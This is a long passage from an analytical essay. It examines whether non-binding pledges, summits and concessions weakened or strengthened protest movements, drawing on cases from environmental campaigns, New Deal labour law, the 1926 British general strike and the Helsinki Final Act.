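One reason is that Gorleben gave campaigners a place to protest and, with each waste transport, an occasion to do so. *The Wendland Movement* (Noka, 2023), a history of resistance in the surrounding district, describes protests that lasted more than four decades and an archive that activists run themselves. People who lived nearby did not need a national campaign to remind them of the problem. American nuclear tests after 1963 took place under a desert, where most people could forget them.

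The German agreement also made a betrayal easy to recognise, because everybody could see what the government had taken back when parliament added 8 or 14 years to a plant's life. Supporters of the Townsend Plan could similarly compare what they got with the $200 a month they had demanded. By contrast, the 1963 treaty allowed underground testing, so the United States broke no rule by doing it. The House resolution on the freeze required nothing, so Reagan could not violate it.

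Party politics may explain part of the difference. The protests shrank while the Greens were in government and grew after the party left it in 2005, much like the pattern Heaney and Rojas found among American Democrats. On this reading, the agreement mattered less than who was in power. But The World reported that the activists insisted on their independence from every party, including the Greens, and the Gorleben protests continued under governments of all kinds. The German movement seems to have had a small core of activists who protested regardless of party and a much larger group of sympathisers whose involvement depended on whether the Greens were in government. The core maintained the organisations and skills, and the sympathisers returned when their party was free to oppose the government.

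The German campaigners also had an easier task. They wanted one parliament to close a fixed number of power stations, and polls showed that most voters agreed. The Freeze needed both the American president and the Soviet government to accept its demand, and after the House vote its members had no obvious next step toward getting that agreement.

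## Did environmental laws, pledges and summits weaken environmental campaigning?

Environmental campaigners have had many more laws, pledges and summits to respond to than anti-nuclear campaigners. Some environmental groups have counted their members for decades, and researchers have surveyed the same people before and after a summit. These records make it easier to see whether support began falling after a promise or was already falling.

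### The chemical industry's pledge

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry. By 1990 only 14 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of it, down from 30 percent in 1980. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member company had to adopt.

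The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution, as King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Companies had to commit to "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide for themselves how much to reduce. In principle, a company could meet this commitment by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress every year. The association, whose approach one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

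American law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox used those reports to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each plant with others of its size in the same branch of the industry.

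Companies that polluted heavily for their branch of the industry were more likely to be members. Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but the gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. They were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had worsened members' performance, though none of their tests suggested that it had helped.

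The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in this period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned outside attention towards companies that had not joined. They also think a shared code can work as a "smoke screen" that makes it harder for outsiders to tell good companies from bad ones. That would make it harder for campaigners to choose a target, though in this case the reporting law gave them another way to tell companies apart.

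King and Lenox thought industry self-regulation programmes needed informed outsiders who could impose penalties. Their example was the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which twice sent its own assessments to the federal regulator. The regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

Responsible Care made certification by outside auditors mandatory in 2005, but this seems to have achieved little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants, although accidents are so rare that a small improvement would be hard to detect. The auditors checked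 management systems, and the program still had no common pollution limit for them to enforce.

The association wrote its Responsible Care pledge while Congress was debating changes to the Clean Air Act, as one would expect if companies were trying to make a law seem unnecessary, but Congress passed the changes in 1990 anyway. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, note that the new law's accident rules had much in common with Responsible Care. Companies had to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what could go wrong and write a prevention plan. Unlike the association's code, the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue over breaches.

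The pledge does not seem to have satisfied organised critics either. The British chemical industry adopted the same guidelines in 1989, and critics used the tenth anniversary to call for stronger regulation, according to Process Engineering's *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action* (2000). These critics were probably the hardest people to reassure, so their persistence is weak evidence about the wider public.

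### Rio and a sympathetic president

At the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments signed a climate convention that set richer countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Five months later Americans elected Bill Clinton, whose running mate, Al Gore, had written a bestselling book about the environment.

Several large American groups shrank in these years, as High Country News' *Some groups hot, some not* reported from figures in The Economist. Bosso and Guber, in *Maintaining Presence*, give later figures for the same groups:

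| Organisation | 1990 | 1993 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace USA | 2,500,000 | 1,700,000 | 250,000 |
| The Wilderness Society | 404,000 | 300,000 | 225,000 |
| Natural Resources Defense Council | 138,000 | 170,000 | 450,000 |

The 2004 figures include "supporters" for some groups, so the columns may not be strictly comparable. But the decline in the early 1990s also affected budgets. Mother Jones' *The Fourth Wave* reported that Greenpeace USA had cut its staff by 40 percent since 1991. In 1994 the Sierra Club decided to cut the next year's spending by about 10 percent, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nation's Green Advocates See Their Groups on Critical List*.

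The timing of the losses does not fit Rio well. The Wilderness Society had about 350,000 members in 1991, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture Notes on Environmental Issues*, so roughly half of its loss came before the summit. The groups had also just been through a boom. The ten largest raised their combined budgets from $218 million in 1985 to $514 million in 1990, according to the Institute for Social Ecology, and some people who join during a boom will leave after a year or two whatever governments do.

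Bosso and Guber connect the losses with the recession of the early 1990s, which can't be the whole explanation. According to a summary by Conservation OnLine, donations to environmental and wildlife groups rose by 2.4 percent in 1991–92, more than any other kind of charitable giving. Some of the support had probably moved to smaller groups. Grist's *Enviro Movement Becoming Decentralized and Diversified* reports that the number of environmental groups with incomes of $1 million or more fell by nearly half between 1995 and 2003, while 4,247 smaller ones formed. Falling membership in famous organisations may therefore exaggerate the movement's decline.

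The Economist's analysts also mentioned local groups and the lack of a clear enemy in the White House. George H. W. Bush was still president for most of the period they were describing, but the second explanation fits the evidence much better over a longer period. Coley and Schachle (2021), in *Growing the Green Giant*, studied the Sierra Club's membership from its founding in 1892. Membership grew by 59 percent in the 1970s, when Congress passed most of the country's major environmental laws, so those laws did not cause it to fall. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise to deregulate industry, the club gained nearly 145,000 members in two years, about twice as many as in the whole of the 1970s. It had 629,532 members in 1990 and 641,679 in 2000, after seven years of Clinton's presidency.

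Coley and Schachle also tested this statistically for the years 1960 to 2016. Membership grew faster under Republican presidents and when American carbon emissions were rising. Which party controlled the House or Senate made no significant difference. The result rests on only seven changes of party in the White House, and members who pay dues may do nothing else for the cause. But it suggests that a friendly president can reassure supporters without signing any agreement, much as the Democrats' election victories seem to have reassured many people who had marched against the Iraq war.

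The pattern held when Donald Trump first took office in 2017 and the Sierra Club reported more than 750,000 members, but it broke when he returned. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025) quotes a New York Times report that the number of dues-paying members had fallen by 27 percent since the start of 2021. A broader count of members and casual supporters dropped in the month after Trump's 2024 victory, although past experience suggested it would surge. By August 2025 it was about 60 percent below its 2019 peak.

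The club began putting less effort into recruiting casual supporters in 2023, but said that most of the fall came earlier. The Times blamed a broader political agenda and the internal strife that followed, according to a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, *The Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. In *Letter From Executive Director Loren Blackford on Recent NYT Coverage*, Blackford (2025) replied that the article dredged up old stories and ignored what the club had done since. Congress passed the largest climate law in American history in 2022, so some supporters may also have felt that they had won. The membership totals don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

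Whatever their cause, the losses of the early 1990s came at a bad time. Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress in 1993 and 1994, yet The Christian Science Monitor reported that Congress had rejected or failed to act on almost all of the environmental agenda. Part of the reason was the "wise use" movement, a coalition of ranchers, miners, loggers and property owners that was flooding Washington with letters and calls. Smaller, angrier groups can outwork a former majority, and the environmental groups were cutting staff at the time.

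### Copenhagen

In December 2009 more than 100 heads of state and government went to Copenhagen to negotiate a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited the emissions of richer countries. They left with a short accord that the conference "took note" of but did not adopt. *The Appeasement Effect of a UN Climate Summit on the German Public* (Brüggemann, De Silva-Schmidt et al., 2017) calls the summit an "epic failure".

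American climate campaigners had a bad year in 2010. Polls early that year found the public less worried about global warming than a year earlier, and in July the Democratic leaders of the Senate gave up on a bill to limit emissions. The Sierra Club's membership rose and fell over the decade and ended it lower than in 2000. If agreements were the main thing that calmed people, failing to reach one should have kept the movement large and angry.

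Much of this slump came before the Copenhagen summit failed, so that failure doesn't explain it either. The Sierra Club lost nearly 60,000 members between 2008 and 2009, and the summit took place in the last weeks of that period. Barack Obama had become president in January 2009, and the United States was in a deep recession. Germany had no obvious slump. The share of people there who named the environment, climate or energy as one of the country's main problems stayed fairly level for more than a decade before 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Polls reveal citizen support for climate action and energy transition*.

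American environmental groups also lost members in a year when governments had agreed on almost nothing at Copenhagen, which makes it harder to blame the Rio agreement for the losses of the early 1990s.

### What Paris did to German opinion

Six years later, in December 2015, governments reached an agreement in Paris with a shared goal of keeping global warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement combines binding procedures with voluntary targets. Each country must submit a climate plan every five years, which is supposed to go further than the last, and must report on its emissions. Governments also review their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023. But they choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them.

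Brüggemann and colleagues surveyed the same 1,121 Germans two weeks before the summit, during it and four weeks after it ended, so a change in the results could not come from a change in who answered. They chose Germany because they expected its public to be unusually interested. About three quarters of respondents noticed some coverage during the summit, but almost 70 percent did not discuss the summit, look for information about it or comment on it online.

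| Share of respondents who… | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| thought a global climate agreement would be effective | 25% | 26% | 30% |
| wanted Germany to play a leading role | 61% | 56% | 56% |
| intended to engage politically on climate change | 28% | 24% | 27% |
| could explain the two-degree limit | 14% | 21% | 21% |

The researchers concluded that the summit had a modest "appeasing" effect. People seemed satisfied that governments had made a deal, and saw less need to act themselves or to push their own government. The study is the closest thing to a direct test of Edelman's idea on a real agreement. The researchers also pointed out that voluntary pledges made public pressure more necessary than ever.

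The timing of the changes makes this conclusion less secure. Support for German leadership and willingness to engage politically both fell between the first two surveys, before negotiators had finished. Willingness to engage then recovered almost completely after the deal. Only the belief that a global agreement could work rose mainly after governments had reached one. Seeing leaders meet may have reassured people more than the text they produced. The study also had no comparison group, and refugees and terrorism dominated the German news that autumn, so other events may have affected the answers.

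Bakaki and Bernauer's experiment on an earlier summit, the 2014 UN climate conference, found less effect. In *Do Global Climate Summits Influence Public Awareness and Policy Preferences*, they gave about 1,200 people positive or negative information about the conference. Both kinds made people more aware of climate change, especially those who had known little about it, but neither significantly changed the policies people wanted.

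### The school strikes

In *Public opinion at a tipping point*, Mahl, Brüggemann and colleagues (2020) repeated the German survey with new samples around the time of the 2018 and 2019 summits. They found people more willing to engage with climate change on several measures and concluded that the appeasement effect had ended. They attributed this to heat waves, warnings from scientists, activism and the political debates that followed.

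Much of the activism came from schoolchildren. In August 2018 Greta Thunberg, who was 15, began a strike outside the Swedish parliament. After the general election that September, she struck every Friday and said she would continue until Sweden's policies were in line with the Paris Agreement. Students in other countries copied her and formed Fridays for Future, which demanded that governments keep warming below 1.5°C.

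The agreement had given them that number, and it had also led to the science behind their deadline. In Paris, governments had asked the UN's climate science panel to report on 1.5°C, and the panel did so in October 2018, seven weeks after Thunberg's first strike. It found that the world would have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 to meet the goal. Teenagers could therefore accuse governments of breaking their own promise, without having to persuade anybody to accept a new aim. Campaigners have also used emissions targets in court, as in the Dutch Urgenda case.

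The strikers kept protesting after governments made further promises. On 20 September 2019, the day organisers counted 1.4 million demonstrators in Germany, the German government announced a package of climate measures. Fridays for Future rejected it as far too weak and continued to protest.

The agreement can't fully explain the strikes, because its goal had existed for almost three years before they began and Europe had just had a very hot, dry summer. Baiardi and Morana (2020), in *Climate Change Awareness*, found that awareness fell across the European Union in 2017 and rose in 2019. They associate the fall with Trump's denial of climate change and his announcement that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, and the rise with Thunberg's activism. Trump's hostility thus doesn't seem to have stirred Europeans in the way it stirred people to join the Sierra Club.

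German engagement with climate change has fallen since its peak in 2019. Climate Matters' *Unveiling the Backlash in Public Opinion on Climate Change* found that the group it calls "deniers" had doubled from 4 to 8 percent of the population by 2023. In November 2025, 26 percent doubted that climate change was happening, and fewer people discussed it with family and friends, according to Climate Matters' *Results from Down2Earth survey*. The researchers suggest that people may be tired of the subject or frustrated with climate policy. Germany had passed a binding climate law at the end of 2019, so some people may also have thought the problem was being dealt with. But the pandemic ended mass strikes a few months later, and the war in Ukraine raised energy prices in 2022, so the law's effect is almost impossible to isolate.

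### Dates, numbers and expectations

The Paris Agreement gave campaigners a clearer standard than Responsible Care did. It set a temperature goal, which people with no legal training could compare with what governments were doing. Responsible Care committed companies only to "ongoing reduction", so a company could meet that commitment by reducing its waste slightly.

A numerical target is not enough to build a movement, though. The climate convention signed at Rio also had one, with a deadline. American emissions in 2000 were well above their 1990 level, but the large American groups did not build a mass campaign around this. The 1.5°C target in the Paris Agreement became important when activists organised around it, at a time when hot weather and a scientific report had already made people anxious. It may also become less useful to campaigners. In 2024 the average global temperature was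 more than 1.5°C above its pre-industrial level for the first time in a calendar year. The target concerns long-term averages, so one hot year does not breach it, but campaigners will find it harder to ask people to prevent something that seems to have happened.

Scheduled dates give campaigners an occasion to protest and journalists a reason to return to the subject. The five-yearly plans under the Paris Agreement provide such dates, and British critics of Responsible Care used an anniversary instead. But these dates don't guarantee high engagement. Researchers carried out all the German surveys during annual UN summits, and engagement was high at some summits and low at others.

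The expectations that campaigners set may also have affected whether their members stayed active after a summit. Before Copenhagen, the United Nations ran a publicity campaign with the slogan "Seal the Deal", and many environmental groups presented the summit as a last chance. Supporters who believed this had little reason to keep campaigning when it failed. Before Paris, several groups assumed that the deal would be inadequate and planned a demonstration for the summit's final day, so that governments would not have the last word. Thousands of people took part on 12 December 2015, a few hours before delegates adopted the agreement.

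Nobody seems to have compared groups that prepared their members with groups that did not, so it is hard to say how many supporters this kept. In 1990 the Sierra Club's executive director, Michael Fischer, said of the victory in Congress that "the next step is implementing the Clean Air Act at the state level," and he wanted to move resources from Washington to the states to do it. The club still lost members over the next three years. Such preparation may do more to keep staff working on a promise than to keep members paying.

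## What happened after labour movements won rights on paper?

Climate campaigners can protest or sue, but workers can also strike, which costs their employer money the same day. Labour movements are therefore a good place to look for promises people could enforce themselves. An American law of 1933 promised workers the right to organise, provided almost no means of enforcement, and led to a wave of strikes. A British concession in 1925 gave the government nine months to prepare for a general strike, and the government then defeated the strike. After the Second World War, American unions won secure contracts but gave up most of their freedom to strike while those contracts ran.

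### Section 7(a)

In April 1933, during the Depression, the US Senate unexpectedly approved a bill to cut the working week to 30 hours without cutting daily pay. President Roosevelt wanted an alternative that business and unions could both accept. The result was the National Industrial Recovery Act, which he signed that June. It suspended antitrust law for two years so that companies in each industry could agree on codes covering prices, wages and hours.

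Unions got Section 7(a) in return. It gave employees "the right to organize and bargain collectively through representatives of their own choosing", and forbade employers to interfere or to make anyone join a company union, meaning an employee organisation that the employer sets up. The sociologist G. William Domhoff recounts on the website *Who Rules America?* that Senator Robert Wagner of New York told Roosevelt there would be no law without this section. Manufacturers tried to soften it and lost in the Senate by 46 votes to 31. Their hard-liners then noticed that the law set no penalties for violating Section 7(a), and decided to stonewall.

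In August 1933 Roosevelt set up a National Labor Board, with Wagner as chairman, to settle disputes and persuade employers to comply. The government's only sanction was to take away an employer's Blue Eagle, the emblem companies displayed to show they were taking part in the recovery programme. By June 1934 only four employers had lost it for violating Section 7(a), according to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the board's modern successor.

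If weak promises calm people, workers should have stopped pressing at this point. Instead, union membership and strikes both rose sharply:

| | 1932 | 1933 | 1934 | 1935 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union members, yearly average | 3,144,000 | 2,973,000 | 3,609,000 | 3,889,000 |
| Strikes | 841 | 1,695 | 1,856 | 2,014 |
| Workers in those strikes | 324,000 | 1,168,000 | 1,467,000 | 1,117,000 |
| Strikes mainly about union organisation | 162 | 533 | 835 | 945 |

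The strike figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strikes in the United States, 1880-1936* (1938) and the agency's later tables. The bottom row shows most clearly that workers were acting on the promise. Strikes over union organisation, such as those over union recognition or workers sacked for joining a union, rose from 19 percent of all strikes in 1932 to 46 percent in 1934.

### Did the promise cause the strikes?

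The economist Leo Wolman, who had held posts in the recovery programme, thought unions had taken the law as a mandate to organise. Unions usually grow in a recovery, and the economy began to recover in the middle of 1933, but he thought this could not be the main reason for their growth. In *Unions Under the Recovery Administration*, Wolman (1936) pointed out that membership had fallen through the prosperous years from 1923 to 1929, and that a great many people were still out of work in 1934.

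Britain is a rough comparison, because its economy was also recovering but its government had made no such promise. According to figures in Wolman (1937), *Union Membership in Great Britain and the United States*, union membership grew 11 percent in Britain between 1933 and 1935 and 31 percent in the United States. American unions had lost a larger share of their members in the Depression, so they may have had more room to recover, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

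*Giving credit to the wrong class*, an article in the socialist magazine Tempest, disputes the law's importance. It counts 869 strikes for union recognition in 1919, when no such law was in force, more than in either 1933 or 1934. This shows that workers can strike in large numbers without a promise from the government. The promise of 1933 may still have had an effect, because striking was much riskier in 1934 than in the boom year of 1919, when strikers could easily find other jobs.

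Testimony from the docks also supports Wolman. A congressional report, reproduced in Who Built America?'s *Congress Investigates the 1934 San Francisco Strike*, describes a longshoremen's union that was "all but defunct" until the Act passed, when it "burst into activity". By the end of August 1933, sailors, ships' firemen and cooks were also making demands. The following year, the longshoremen's strike closed the port of San Francisco.

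But the largest gains in membership came in industries where unions had more than Section 7(a) to rely on. The miners' union and the main women's clothing union together accounted for more than a third of the growth in 1934. Clothing unions had seats on the bodies that enforced their industry's codes. Those codes barred shops from selling dresses without an official label, which a manufacturer could lose for breaking the code. Unions in steel, cars, rubber and textiles had much less help of this kind, and *The Next Years* (Wolman 1936) described these industries as still almost entirely unorganised three years after the Act.

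### From a promise to a law

Employers also responded to the promise by rapidly setting up company unions, which let them say that their employees already had representatives. Wolman thought that by 1936 these schemes might cover more workers than the trade unions did. Rexford Tugwell, an official in Roosevelt's government, recalled in a memoir quoted by Spartacus Educational's *National Labor Relations Act* that Weirton Steel, Ford and the Budd manufacturing company either refused to comply or used company unions to avoid bargaining. The government sued Weirton but failed to get a preliminary injunction. In *United States v. Weirton Steel Co* (1935), the judge heard 283 witnesses and ruled for the company.

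Wagner was an unusual ally in office because he had fought for Section 7(a) and then, as chairman of the board, had to deal with the employers who ignored it. The board settled 1,019 strikes but could not make a determined company obey. In February 1934 Wagner introduced a bill for a permanent board that could hold elections and order employers to stop "unfair labor practices".

Congress did not pass Wagner's bill in 1934. Faced with mounting strikes, it let Roosevelt replace the first board with another that had no more power to enforce Section 7(a), although the new board's decisions became a foundation for later policy. Democrats enlarged their majorities in the November 1934 elections, and in May 1935 the Senate passed a new version of the bill. Eleven days later the Supreme Court struck down the Recovery Act, including Section 7(a). Roosevelt signed the National Labor Relations Act,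 usually called the Wagner Act, on 5 July.

The Wagner Act kept the rights promised in 1933 and added the means to enforce them. It prohibited employer practices including dominating or funding a labour organisation and discriminating against union members in hiring and firing. It created the present NLRB, which could hold elections and issue orders that federal courts would enforce. A union that won a majority would represent everyone in the workplace.

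Even this law was slow to have much effect. By the end of May 1936, after eight months of work, the NLRB had received 982 cases involving about 204,000 workers. Large employers refused to accept its decisions, and several courts blocked its inquiries. Wolman judged that the law had so far done little for union growth. The Supreme Court upheld the Act only in April 1937, two months after a long sit-down strike forced General Motors to recognise the car workers' union. That year, 1.86 million workers went on strike.

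Section 7(a) led to a stronger law, but that law did not work until workers had struck again and employers had lost in court. The historian Sanford Jacoby describes how the NLRB then closed down many company unions, while others joined national unions. *Federal Protection of Labor* puts total union membership at about 11 million in 1941, up from less than 3 million in 1933.

### Red Friday

In the summer of 1925, Britain's coal owners gave notice that they would cut miners' wages. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, promised to support the miners. On 29 July, Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin said the government would not subsidise miners' wages, according to the University of Warwick's *Build-up to the General Strike*. The next day the TUC ordered an embargo on the movement of coal. On 31 July, known as Red Friday, Baldwin gave way.

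Under the terms set out in Spartacus Educational's *The Outbreak of the 1926 General Strike (Classroom Activity)*, the government would cover, until 1 May 1926, the gap between what the owners would pay and what the miners wanted. Meanwhile, a royal commission under Sir Herbert Samuel, a former home secretary, would study how to reorganise the industry. The owners suspended their notices, and the unions suspended their action.

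The miners received money under this agreement, so it was not symbolic. But it did not settle what would happen when the money stopped.

The unions celebrated Red Friday as a great victory. Many of them were still ashamed of "Black Friday" in 1921, when the railway and transport unions had left the miners to fight alone. History Today's *Black Friday, 1921* calls Red Friday "an empty triumph" that gave the unions false confidence. According to History & Policy (2026), the government was furious at having to give in and resolved to be ready next time.

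The government had an emergency organisation in place a week after Red Friday, according to Tony Cliff and Donny Gluckstein, socialist writers who are very critical of the TUC's leaders. It divided the country into ten districts, each under a civil commissioner, with 150 road officers and 80 areas for recruiting labour. In September a volunteer body, the Organisation for the Maintenance of Supplies, announced that it would help keep goods moving during a strike. Baldwin later told his biographer, G. M. Young, that the government had not been ready in 1925.

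The TUC did much less, even though its own special committee reported that its task was unfinished. Many union leaders hoped that the commission would produce a settlement, and open preparations for a general strike would have made it easier for ministers to accuse the unions of planning a revolution.

The commission reported in March 1926 and recommended substantial wage cuts along with its plans for reorganising the industry. The miners rejected the cuts. The subsidy ended on 30 April, the owners locked the miners out on 1 May, and the TUC called its general strike two days later. After nine days it called the strike off without winning anything. The miners held out for months, and most eventually went back to longer hours and lower pay. Parliament banned sympathetic strikes the following year.

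Red Friday weakened British unions by giving their opponent time to prepare. It did not cause workers to leave their unions. Membership fell by less than 1 percent in 1925, then by 5 percent in 1926, the year of the defeat, to 5,219,000. By 1928 it was 4,806,000. The concession did not make workers less willing to strike either, since well over a million of them stopped work to support the miners in May 1926.

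Deadlines usually help campaigners, but this one helped the government at least as much. The government and the unions both knew the date of the next confrontation nine months ahead, and the government made more use of that knowledge.

### The post-war contract

American unions came out of the Second World War with legal protection and millions of members, and they increasingly relied on written contracts. *The Contentious Politics of Industrial Democracy* calls this system "workplace contractualism" and traces its legal origins to the Wagner Act. In a typical contract, the company recognised the union as its workers' only representative and agreed on pay and conditions for a fixed period. In exchange, the union promised not to strike until the contract expired.

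Between contract negotiations, a grievance procedure took the place of the strike. If a foreman sped up an assembly line in 1936, the workers might have sat down until he slowed it again. Under a contract, they normally had to work at the new speed and file a complaint. A union official would take it up with the foreman, then with more senior managers, and finally with an outside arbitrator, who might not decide for months. If the workers stopped the line anyway, the company could discipline them, and union officials had to tell them to go back to work. From 1947, federal law let companies sue a union for breaking its contract.

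In *The New Men of Power* (1948), the sociologist C. Wright Mills called the union leader a "manager of discontent". A leader needs angry members to bargain, but also has to show the employer that he can keep them at work once he has signed a contract. According to the essay *C. Wright Mills's New Men of Power*, Mills had high hopes for Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, but feared that he might end up guaranteeing industry "disciplined workers". By the mid-1950s, according to the *Dissent* article *The New Men of Power*, union leaders had become attached to "the collective bargaining routine", and the movement looked stagnant.

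In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Piven and Cloward argued that poor people win concessions by disruption, and that governments and employers respond partly by recognising organisations, because an organisation can negotiate and then restrain its members. They developed this general theory by examining the unemployed and industrial workers of the 1930s, the civil rights movement and the welfare rights movement. In their account, an organisation's leaders come to depend on recognition and dues, and put their effort into recruitment and meetings. On this view, organisers who build a large membership during an uprising help to end it.

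### Did unions end the disruption or protect the gains?

The origins of Section 7(a) do not fit this theory well. Timothy Massad, in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, argues that disruption could not have won it, because there were very few strikes at the time. Unions got it by bargaining with politicians who needed their support. Massad accepts that the strikes that followed forced the government to clarify what Section 7(a) meant, but complains that Piven and Cloward's narrative blurs this with the claim that disruption won it. Domhoff similarly thinks historians give the 1934 strikes too much credit for the Wagner Act, since the 1933 Senate vote had already shown that unions and their liberal allies could win if southern Democrats did not oppose them.

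Strikes did not simply decline after unions won recognition. The number of strikers fell from 1.86 million in 1937 to 577,000 in 1940, as Piven and Cloward would expect, but the recession of 1937–38 had made striking riskier. In 1946, after wartime restraints ended, about 4.6 million workers went on strike, the most in American history, and established unions organized nearly all the big strikes. Large strikes continued for decades. Union contracts mostly moved strikes to the date the contract expired, which gave employers time to build up stocks.

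The theory's strongest evidence concerns the period between those dates, when workers lost the right to stop production over line speed or unfair dismissals. These were the disputes in which a small group could act on its own. Losing that right made it harder for workers to surprise an employer, and probably harder for new activists to learn how to lead.

Critics reply that somebody has to enforce a gain after the excitement has passed. Gamson had found that well-organised groups did better, and in 1984 he and Emilie Schmeidler argued that organisations can encourage disruption as well as dampen it. The Wagner Act depended on organisations in practice. The NLRB could not open a case until somebody filed a charge or asked for an election, and a worker without a union might not know how to do either, or might be afraid to.

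After Section 7(a), the American Federation of Labor, the main national federation, directly set up many local unions that did not last. There were 673 in August 1933 and 1,788 a year later, with about 50 members each on average. Over the following year the federation suspended 510 of them and another 110 disbanded. Total membership still rose because the surviving unions grew, but hundreds of groups of workers who had organised in the initial enthusiasm had lost their union within two years.

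Piven and Cloward could answer that even the unions that lasted eventually failed to protect their gains. About a third of American workers belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and only about 6 percent of those in private companies do now. Manufacturing jobs disappeared, employers became more hostile, and Congress weakened the Wagner Act in 1947, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the unions' own caution. A movement that had relied on spontaneous strikes would have faced the same changes without lawyers, strike funds or negotiators. The evidence favours the view that disruption did much to win recognition and that durable unions kept many of the gains for a generation, but accepted a real loss of power through the no-strike clause to do so.

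### What made a promise mobilize people

Workers could claim their rights under Section 7(a) only by joining a union, and the employer then had to bargain, refuse or set up a company union. Each refusal gave workers a personal grievance that the government recognised as justified. After Red Friday, by contrast, the miners received the subsidy without any further action, and a commission would make the next decision.

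The terms on strikes also mattered. Section 7(a) did not require unions to give up strikes, Red Friday suspended them, and the post-war contract banned them for years at a time. An earlier American promise suggests how much this matters. In 1918 a wartime labour board endorsed the right to organise in language much like Section 7(a)'s, but the government discouraged strikes to keep war production going. By Tempest's count, strikes for recognition fell from 799 to 584 that year, then peaked in 1919. The war itself explains some of the fall, because many workers were reluctant to strike while soldiers were fighting.

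People also need an organisation that can help them act on a promise. In 1933 the American Federation of Labor and its affiliates still had more than 30,000 local unions, and the miners' and clothing unions had begun recruiting before the Act passed. Workers therefore had unions to join when the government said they could organise. A voluntary pledge about AI safety gives the public no comparable right to exercise, since only the companies can carry it out. Contracts can give workers such rights, and American screenwriters won clauses on AI in theirs after a strike in 2023.

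## When has a weak agreement made a movement stronger?

Section 7(a) helped workers because it gave them a right they could exercise. Campaigners can also use a promise that gives them no such right, by quoting it to the people who made it. Some scholars think a weak agreement can in this way raise mobilization above what it would otherwise have been, even before anyone implements it, and that the extra pressure makes implementation more likely.

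Campaigners can judge a government against its promise, as the school strikers did with the 1.5°C goal, and any review meetings give them a forum. They can also accuse the government of hypocrisy, which embarrasses it in front of the people it signed the agreement to impress.

If a weak agreement strengthens a movement by giving it a text to quote, new groups should form after the signing and quote it, activity should rise around review dates, and signatories should make some effort to stop the quoting. Evidence that the same people had been campaigning all along and had only changed the document they cited would count against the idea.

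### The Helsinki Final Act

Thomas (2001) makes the boldest claim of this kind in *The Helsinki Effect*, arguing that a non-binding 1975 declaration contributed directly to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe by giving opposition groups a common platform.

Thirty-five governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and its allies, signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 after two years of talks. The agreement was largely symbolic. It had no penalties, inspectors or deadline for improving human rights, and the signatories recorded that it was not eligible for registration with the United Nations as a treaty. They promised to respect human rights and confirmed the right of individuals "to know and act upon" them. They also promised not to intervene in each other's internal affairs. LeBlanc's (2002) review of *The Helsinki Effect* describes this principle as apparently contradicting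 the promise on human rights.

According to the National Security Archive (2006), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Helsinki Final Act believing he had an understanding with the Americans that it protected Europe's post-war borders and ruled out interference. He does not seem to have foreseen how protesters would use the humanitarian clauses. He had also agreed that each government would publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and that representatives would meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how far governments had carried it out.

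In October 1975 the KGB, the Soviet security police, reported that protests had decreased. By the end of the year protests had increased again, and dissidents were using the Helsinki Final Act to invite pressure from abroad. On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov founded the Moscow Helsinki Group with a few activists in the flat of Andrei Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident. Its members collected reports of human rights violations and sent them to the governments that had signed the Act. Activists formed similar groups in Ukraine and Lithuania that November and in Georgia in January 1977.

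The group also appealed to Millicent Fenwick, an American congresswoman, who led the creation of a US Helsinki Commission with members from both houses of Congress and three government departments. In 1978 Americans founded Helsinki Watch, a private monitoring organization that grew into Human Rights Watch.

KGB papers suggest that the accusation of hypocrisy hurt. In a top-secret memo of January 1977, *About measures to end the hostile activity*, the KGB complained to the party leadership that the groups were sending the West slanderous material meant to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity.

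In the same month, opponents of the Czechoslovak government released a petition called Charter 77, signed by about 300 people, to foreign correspondents. According to the Center for History and New Media, the arrest of a rock band had prompted the campaign. In RFE/RL's *Text of Charter 77* (1997), the signatories politely welcome the government's acceptance of two United Nations human rights covenants, then go through the covenants article by article to show that Czechoslovaks have these rights "on paper only". They say the name refers partly to the review conference due in Belgrade that year.

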